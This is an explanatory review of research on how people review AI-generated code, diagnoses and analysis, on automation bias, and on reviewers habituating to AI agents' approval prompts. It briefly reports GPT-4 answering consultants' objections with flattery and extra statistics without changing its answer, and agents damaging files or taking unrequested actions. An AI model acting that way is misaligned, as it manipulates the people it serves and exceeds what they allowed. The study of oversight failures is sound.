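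Project rules on AI-assisted contributions are typically short. According to Gao and colleagues, one project tells contributors to start the message attached to an AI-assisted change with "AI:", and another warns that "an AI summary isn't enough by itself". But most projects had no rule. Even among 145 projects whose documents mentioned coding agents, only 19 gave any guidance on using them to contribute. Four of the 19 wrote theirs after the first AI-assisted pull requests had arrived.

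Larger organisations disagree about whether people should review all code. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, require human review of every pull request. The software company StrongDM instead tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

Maintainers have also closed off some channels for sending them work. The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on, ended payments to outsiders for reporting security bugs in order to stop low-quality AI submissions, according to a January 2026 article in The Register cited by Agarwal and colleagues. Such measures can shut out people who would have done good work. Afroz and colleagues followed 294 projects and estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was about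 18% lower than it would have been without the growth of AI-generated contributions, according to Rahman and colleagues. The lower rate could reflect worse submissions, more suspicious maintainers, or both.

Individual reviewers apply their own rules. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-authored pull requests, and asked how they handled newcomers they suspected of submitting AI output without much thought. Of the respondents, 55.6% wanted newcomers to show they understood the change before review, and 38.1% expected them to discuss the problem with the project first. Only 12.6% said they closed pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output, and about a sixth gave such submissions no special treatment. Many of these conditions move part of the checking back to the author, who is usually better placed to do it.

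### What reviewers at a large company say

Newman and colleagues studied whether reviewers feel overwhelmed and why they skip things, which logs don't record. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company where nearly everyone has access to AI tools, choosing most of them for their especially heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on pull requests. The survey ran in July and August 2026 and drew 2,590 usable responses, about 9% of those invited. People struggling with review may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages below could overstate the strain.

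Among respondents who had worked professionally before AI-assisted programming, 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of review had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Of those asked about particular problems, 60% said they saw pull requests that were too large more often than before, and 13% said they saw them less often. Respondents also reported doing less thorough reviews than they wanted more often (47%) rather than less often (19%), and feeling more pressure to hurry (42%) rather than less (13%). One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

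The interviews suggest some reasons why the extra code is hard to read. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their email, which the team discovered only after merging it. Another said he used to read code from colleagues with a good record less closely, but no longer could because he did not know how much of it they had written or understood. That shortcut had saved reviewers a great deal of time, and without it they have to check a senior engineer's pull request as closely as an intern's.

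The survey did not support some of the complaints from the interviews. Interviewees thought that authors respected their time less and that the same mistakes kept coming back, but survey respondents said both problems were less common than before AI. They also complained less often about pull request descriptions that lacked necessary context, perhaps because AI now writes descriptions for authors who used to write almost nothing. The interviewees were mostly senior people with heavy loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly, so their accounts may be accurate but not typical.

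Newman and colleagues tested whether people had less difficulty keeping up if they used AI for reviewing or saw more AI-generated comments on the pull requests they reviewed. None of the four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not. These results bear directly on the remedy adopted by the company with the order to double output.

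This does not show that AI review makes things worse, because developers overwhelmed by pull requests have the most reason to try it. One interviewee built his own reviewing agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. Of the respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But trials with programmers have shown that people's estimates of their own speed with AI are unreliable. Automated comments also need checking. Of those who had seen them, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 54% said the AI missed something important at least half the time. A reviewer who has to judge both the code and the AI's comments may do a better review without finishing any sooner.

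### Reviewability debt

A pull request can be correct and still be hard to review. Suppose an AI agent rewrites a payment module, all the tests pass and the description reads well, but nobody says why the change was needed, which cases the author tried or who will look after the code next year. The reviewer has to work all of this out. Rahman and colleagues call this reviewability debt, the extra work that falls to reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its intent, scope, validation or ownership unresolved.

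Reviewability debt is named after technical debt, the extra work that hastily written code creates for whoever modifies it, possibly years later. Reviewability debt affects the reviewer immediately, through extra checking, repeated questions and delays to everything else in the queue, and the author may never notice it. An unfinished change can carry little of this debt if its author explains the aim, marks the uncertain parts and keeps the scope narrow.

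A fluent description of a code change is no longer a sign that the author understood it. Respondents in the 239-person survey had adapted to this. Their most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 64.9%. Very large pull requests and changes in behaviour without tests came next, at 51.0% each.

Passing the automatic tests was often not enough either. The survey asked about changes that passed the tests and were described as tidying the code without altering what it did. If a human had written the change, 52.3% of respondents were likely to accept it without further explanation, compared with 19.7% if an AI had written it. Tests often miss small changes in behaviour, so a reviewer has to trust the author's claim that there are none. The gap may be exaggerated, because the survey always asked about the human version first and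 worded the AI question somewhat differently.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to ask reviewers what evidence they need before approving a change. For human-written changes, the most common answer was tests that covered the risky behaviour, chosen by 41.0%, while 28.5% relied on reasoning through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, 55.2% relied on their own reasoning and 23.8% on tests. Reviewers have some reason to be wary of tests here, because the same AI may have written both the code and the tests, and any misunderstanding of the task would then appear in both.

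Among reviewers who found AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common difficulty was missing project context, mentioned by 40.5%. They had to find out whether the change fitted earlier design decisions, unwritten constraints and code that already existed elsewhere. Close to 30% mentioned having to work out why the change existed, and similar shares mentioned finding someone who could answer for it and looking for errors beneath clean-looking code. To clarify complicated logic, half of the respondents would ask the person who had prompted the AI, compared with 70.9% who would ask a human author. More respondents would run or inspect the tests for AI-written code than for human-written code, and 20.5% would rewrite part of the logic as a check, nearly double the share for human-written code.

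Respondents used about three methods of checking on both AI-written and human-written changes, but for the AI-written ones they replaced quick methods with slower ones. Asking a colleague takes a minute of the reviewer's time, while running the program, tracing its connections to other code or rewriting a piece of it can take an hour. This fits the longer waiting times for AI-labelled changes at the company He and colleagues studied.

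The survey seems to fit less well with that company's growing number of silent approvals. In it, 43.9% of reviewers said they would block an AI-written change if they could not resolve a doubt in time, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. People may be stricter in a questionnaire than when they are busy, and the survey did not observe anyone reviewing. But the two sets of findings also make different comparisons. The survey compared AI-written changes with human-written ones, and when He and colleagues did the same with pull requests from the same author and month, the AI-labelled ones were as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. The decline in review appears only in comparison with earlier years, before the queue tripled. Reviewers could be at least as careful with AI-written changes as with the others waiting that month, and still give the average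 change less attention than it would have received in 2024.

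## How well do people catch mistakes in AI-generated work?

Approval logs do not record how many faults reviewers miss, so researchers test reviewers on items whose faults the researchers already know. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 AI-written reports, ten of which contain a serious fault. She rejects six of the faulty reports and an average of 4.5 of the 90 sound ones. Her detection rate is 60%, and her false alarm rate, the share of sound reports she rejects, is 5%. Of the 89.5 reports she passes, four are faulty, or about 4.5%, compared with 10% without review.

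The usefulness of her checking also depends on how common faulty reports are. If only one report in 100 were faulty, she would reject about eight sound reports for every faulty one she caught. If half were faulty, nearly 30% of the reports she passed would be faulty, even though she was checking just as well.

### Planted faults in code

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, could judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition a function's result must meet and raises an error if it does not. Some researchers hope that people can check a few AI-written assertions instead of reading a whole program. Participants saw a short function, a description of what it should do and an assertion from one of OpenAI's older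 models, and judged whether the assertion was correct. About half were wrong.

The programmers rejected only 49% of the wrong assertions (their detection rate) but also rejected 26% of the correct ones (their false alarm rate). If the reviewer with 100 reports had those rates, about 7% of the reports she passed would be faulty, and more than four in five of those she rejected would be sound.

Accuracy varied widely between functions, which the averages don't show. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. Its wrong assertion looked reasonable but failed for lists that contained the same item twice. Only 10% of participants recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct version as correct. For "match_parens", however, 82% spotted the wrong assertion and only 18% accepted the right one. The programmers were therefore not simply agreeing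 with whatever the AI had written.

The programmers rated their confidence at about four out of five whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97. The second group would not necessarily have caught it with more time, because people who already suspect a fault spend time confirming it. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, but in 14 of the 18 they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. Intuition played a part in 12 of their 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were mistaken.

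Detection was lower still, about 39%, in the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where the faulty code passed its visible checks. An AI review does not necessarily help people find the most serious faults. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of code with planted faults, and in some of them they worked from a review by ChatGPT. They considered most of ChatGPT's points valid, but its help significantly increased only the number of low-severity issues they found. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI reviews redirected the developers' attention without saving time or making them more confident. Today's models find many more bugs than ChatGPT did in 2024, so the result may not hold for them. Developers who work through an AI's list of faults may still have less attention left for faults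 it missed.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the unaltered recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

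If the bad advice affected only the three altered cases, first-choice accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower in the group that received it. But the trial had no group without access to AI, so some or all of that gap may come from the good advice the other group received. In a follow-up with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points, according to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

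When physicians answer a question before seeing the AI's answer, researchers can separate the errors the AI caused from those it failed to correct. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the choice of CORA, an AI system that displays the medical passages it relied on, and could change their own. CORA made its mistakes itself; the researchers did not plant them. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the results differed greatly between the questions CORA got right and those it got wrong.

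| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA tended to make mistakes on questions that the physicians also found hard, and seeing its wrong answers made the physicians do even worse. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA did not. Physicians kept their right answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one displayed passage supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support.

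That difference is large, but it comes from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages seemed supportive. A physician who was already unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch her answer. Some of the overall gain may also come from thinking about a question twice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell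 from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the 7% is not the share of bad advice that experts accepted. Calculated the same way, the dermatology result would be 17 of 736, or about 2%. The pathology experts also benefited less from AI. It corrected only 29 of their judgements, fewer than the 38 it made wrong, whereas correct advice in the dermatology study repaired 110 answers.

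### Professionals who check text and analysis

People catch mistakes much more often when the mistakes are visible on the page. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues added common errors, such as omissions, spelling mistakes and mixing up left and right, to 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while less senior specialists and trainees caught 80.0%. GPT-4 caught 82.7% and was much faster. A reader can find many of these errors by comparing sentences within a report, but has to look at the image again to find out that it was misread.

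Review also improves notes that software writes from doctors' speech. *For the record*, an overview of the technology in health care, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction of nearly nine-tenths is better than almost any result from the experiments with wrong advice. Errors may be easier to catch in these notes because a clinician who was in the room remembers what was said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

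A business analysis gives reviewers less to check against. When consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 in 2023 on a business case chosen because the AI tended to get it wrong, they were about 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than colleagues without AI. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a later study in which Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined how 72 of the firm's consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers. The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. When the consultant pushed back further, it offered apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but did not change its conclusion.

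A long defence with new figures can feel like verification, although the figures come from the same model that made the claim. However, the logs do not show how often a consultant would have been right to keep objecting. Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the business case has one correct answer and notes that the model dates from 2023. Current models may concede more readily, but questioning them would still not be a reliable check, because a model that gives in to any objection will also abandon correct answers.

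Even experts whose task is to judge AI output may not verify it themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews, some written by AI, of papers from Nature-family journals. Some of the AI reviews reported problems in a paper's code, which one scientist admired because reading code takes too long to do regularly. Another agreed with a criticism without going through all of the code, and a third asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, whether a claim was correct and accepted its answer.

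### When a person and an AI do better together

Whether review adds anything depends on what one compares it with. The dermatologists did better with CORA than without it, but CORA alone would have done better still. Accepting every one of its answers would have given them 644 right out of 736, or 87.5%, instead of 608. When they overruled CORA or stuck to a different answer, they gained 31 correct answers on the questions it got wrong and lost 67 on those it got right. In general, a person who overrules an AI improves on it only if

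AI's error rate × share of its errors put right > AI's success rate × share of its correct answers spoiled

The physicians corrected 34% of CORA's errors but changed 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, their review would have improved accuracy if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time, but it was wrong only 12.5% of the time. As an AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to get wrong, so a reviewer whose skill stays the same can start to lower accuracy instead of raising it.

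Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern across many fields in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. Their meta-analysis pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average loss was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis or judging whether something was fake. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended towards gains, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

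The difference between decisions and creation makes sense for review, because overruling a correct diagnosis turns a right answer into a wrong one, while rejecting a sound draft usually just means spending time redoing it. A person can also keep the good parts of a draft that is only partly right. Most experiments in the meta-analysis predate modern language models, and many used AI that offered a single prediction.

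Several trials since then have tested language models with physicians. In the best known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had access to it evidently did not make full use of its advice.

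Later trials have found better results from pairing clinicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than those without it, but took more time. In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used a system in which clinician and AI each assessed the case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Clinicians did better with this system than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. The pair did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* also cites a newer meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians with a language model outperform unaided clinicians on several diagnostic measures. This is an easier test than outperforming whichever is better alone, the clinician or the AI, and the result is limited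 by large differences between studies and a substantial risk of bias.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI may help physicians more when they are trained to use it or when it is part of a collaborative routine. Their training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors, although it may have helped them use good advice.

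### What raises or lowers detection

The share of wrong items that people catch varies from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, depending on who checks what.

| Who checked what | Share caught or answered correctly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists, reports with planted errors | 89% | *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* |
| Less senior radiologists, the same reports | 80% | *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* |
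| Programmers, wrong assertions | 49% | Kaufman and Murali |
| Very experienced radiologists, images with a wrong suggestion | 46% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Programmers, faulty code that passed its checks | 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Physicians, questions that CORA answered wrongly | 34% | Chanda and colleagues |
| Inexperienced radiologists, images with a wrong suggestion | 20% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |

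These figures measure somewhat different things. The programmers judging assertions only had to say that something was wrong, while the physicians and radiologists also had to give the right answer. A physician who distrusted CORA but chose another wrong option counts as a failure, although she may have noticed the mistake.

Most of the medical evidence suggests that expertise helps people catch AI mistakes. When the AI suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many images correctly as inexperienced ones, though they still got over half wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the level they reached without AI. Among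 the programmers, however, Kaufman and Murali found no sign that general experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions improved accuracy. One possible reason is that an experienced radiologist can rate an image without help and notice that the suggestion differs, while programming experience may not provide a similar independent answer about whether a dense line of logic covers every case. This is only a guess, and a study with 86 participants could have missed a moderate effect of experience.

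Neither the pathology experiment nor Kaufman and Murali's study shows that an extra ten minutes per item would raise the detection rate. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, which stayed at about 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. The researchers had too few usable cases for their planned statistical test, so their analysis was purely descriptive. In Kaufman and Murali's study, people took longer when they caught a mistake than when they missed one, but the researchers did not vary how much time people had.

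People also catch fewer mistakes when the work is hard to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer to the AI more when its output is harder to verify. The output that most needs checking, such as an unfamiliar calculation or a summary of sources the reader has never opened, therefore gets the least scrutiny.

Confidence in the AI is harder to isolate, because people have good reason to trust a system that is usually right. The AI's first ten suggestions to the radiologists were all correct, so they had some reason to rely on the eleventh. But trust can also form on little evidence. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for reviewing research literature whether they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two said they would, even though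 the system stops at several points to require a person's approval. The study did not test whether those 22 would have missed more errors than the others.

An error is more dangerous when it comes with apparent evidence. In the dermatology study, physicians received the AI's passages so that they could check its answers, but a passage about the right disease could seem to support the wrong answer. *AI Consilium* reports that visual explanations did not fix the problem either when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations.

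### How far laboratory tasks resemble real work

Experimenters plant many faults to measure detection with few participants. About half of the assertions were wrong, as were half of the altered set of recommendations in Pakistan and 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. People who meet many faults have more reason to stay alert, so laboratory detection rates may overstate how often people catch mistakes made by reliable tools. Chanda and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using CORA's natural errors, but this left only 48 cases in which a physician could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

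Other features of experiments push in the opposite direction. The dermatologists were told not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside sources, which rules out most of what a conscientious physician would do with a surprising answer. They read written cases and could not examine a patient or order a test. The programmers had no colleague to ask and did not have to live with the code afterwards. People might catch more mistakes if they had those options and a real patient or client. On the other hand, study participants know they are being watched and have no other work waiting, which may help them catch more than they would in practice.

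Field evidence is scarce because someone has to establish afterwards which outputs were wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of automated readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians caught the other three-quarters of the errors, a larger share than most participants caught in the experiments with wrong advice. They could look at the recording itself, and many would have learned to read one without a machine.

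## Why do reviewers look less closely as approvals pile up?

Most experiments on detection test people in a single sitting. At work, a reviewer sees the same kind of request hundreds of times, and approving it rarely has bad consequences that she can see. Her attention to such requests can decline with repetition, which is called habituation. Evidence on code reviews and on permissions given to a coding agent suggests that people approve more readily or catch less as requests accumulate. Habituation could explain this, but so could an overlong queue, or reviewers reasonably checking less if the AI has become more reliable.

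### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked how individual reviewers changed over about seven months of 2025. They used a public collection of pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub, in projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). For the 400 people who had reviewed ten or more of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews between them, they compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with their latest tenth. The approval rates are below half because many reviews end in a comment without a verdict.

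| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of the reviews to 36.8% in the second, a smaller increase than between the first and last tenths. Comments per review fell by 22% between those tenths. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

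Reviewers did not become more lenient about everything, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The approval rate for agents' pull requests was seven points below the human rate in January and ten points above it in June. However, developers may have begun giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones, which would raise the agents' rate and lower the human rate even if reviewers had not changed. Yu and colleagues found that agents' pull requests had not become smaller, but size is a poor guide to difficulty.

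The researchers consider habituation the most likely explanation, mainly because of how reviewers' comments changed. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those who cut their comments most. But fewer comments don't necessarily mean less inspection. A comment usually records a problem, so someone who reads every line of a better change will also write less. All four of the main agents were updated during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

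Yu and colleagues also found that the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did. But the two rise together, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, which is little data for separating their effects.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take one action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with these prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

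About 17% of testers refused the planted command early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people and don't show how any one person's attention changed. Unless Anthropic placed the command at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start. Even early in the session, about five in six testers approved the command, so fading attention can explain only a small part of the failure to catch it.

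Much of the rest may come from the setting, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such permissions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on prompts, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Testers who suspected that nothing real was at stake could therefore have clicked through for the same reason a careful developer would in such an environment.

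Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company sells Claude Code with this check built in, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It did not report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests tire people out and that the check is the better solution, but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security results.

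Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In the usage data, people approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Little can be inferred from the 97% alone, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless and wanted. The higher rejection rate for plans shows that people do push back when a request gives them something to judge, although rejecting a plan may often mean only asking for a change to one step. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

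An outside replication would need researchers with no product to sell and testers working on projects they care about. The researchers would have to plant the command after a randomly chosen number of prompts, to separate the effect of repetition from differences between fast and slow testers. They should also vary the share of dangerous commands and count how many harmless ones testers refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes further measures for testing whether human approval is real, including how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the system stops before they take effect.

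### Repetition or too much work

If habituation is the cause, reviewers' attention should fade with repetition and return when a request looks unusual. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues described something like this. Of those surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which is probably an underestimate because people don't always notice their attention slipping. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests.

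Anthropic's testers did not look closely at a command that was clearly dangerous. One reason may be that prompts look much the same until the reviewer reads the command inside, so someone who has stopped reading cannot see that a request is unusual. Plans vary more, which might be why users still engage with them.

Overload, by contrast, should reduce attention to everything in the queue, whoever wrote it. Some evidence supports this. In the pull requests that Bodkin and colleagues examined, human comments per thousand changed lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026 to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for changes without. Growing trust in AI can't easily explain a decline this broad. However, larger pull requests would also lower the figure, and some changes without traces of AI use probably contain AI-written code. At the company that ordered double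 output, silent approvals rose as the queue tripled, which also fits overload.

The reviewers Yu and colleagues followed also seem to have had growing queues. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. That time includes waiting, so it does not show that anyone read more slowly. Overload alone would not explain why the same projects approved fewer human-written changes over those months, unless busy reviewers saved their effort for work they considered riskier. Longer waits also had almost no association with approval.

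Approval prompts become a burden because there are so many of them. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, which the analysis attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session would otherwise bring. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user would have had trouble judging it. The analysis includes only cases that ended in damage, so it cannot show how often people skip the prompts without harm.

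Reviewers who get fewer requests do not necessarily check them more closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass for 25 dollars. People who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the seven and took about eight seconds per decision. For another group, a model automatically approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for people to review. This group blocked about 54% of the seven, even though all seven were among the ten requests they reviewed.

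Perhaps they assumed that anything the model passed on to them was probably fine, or perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. They may also not have minded the extra actions. In both groups, more than four in five people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers might welcome such a call, so approving it does not show inattention.

### Why rare faults are easy to miss

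People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In some experiments, lowering only the target's prevalence, the share of displays that contain it, raised the share of targets missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and it has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

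*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, a large shift in what Woods called the response criterion. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items, stayed about the same, so a radiologist who misses a rare tumour may still have the skill to recognise it. The criterion shifted as much for professionals as for novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, perhaps because weaker results went unpublished, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the average.

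The effect was larger when people learned after each display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. People who approve an agent's commands get similar feedback, since nearly every approval ends without a problem.

Boredom may be part of the reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The effects of rarity and habituation may therefore be hard to separate, because a long run of displays with nothing to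 find makes attention drift.

The rarity explanation fits Anthropic's experiment well. Testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, and the more harmless prompts they had seen, the more reason they had to expect another. People in Yan's study saw seven problem actions among 18 and caught far more of them. But the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity, since Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday errands instead of commands. People who review an agent's work, including Yan's participants, are also not looking for a known shape like the letter T.

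Rarity explains the code reviews less well. In the first tenth of their reviews, people requested changes 11% of the time and left about one comment per review, so problems were not rare at first. Rarity could still have played a part later. If agents improved during 2025, the remaining faults became scarcer and therefore easier to miss.

### When looking less closely is reasonable

Looking less closely can be the right response to a system that seldom fails. Suppose that reading a prompt takes five seconds, that one command in 10,000 would do damage, and that the damage would take eight hours to repair. Repairs would then average about three seconds per prompt, so reading every prompt would take longer than fixing the damage. If the repair took 100 hours, the average would be 36 seconds per prompt, and reading them all would save time, provided the reader noticed the bad command. Trust should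 therefore shrink when something important could break.

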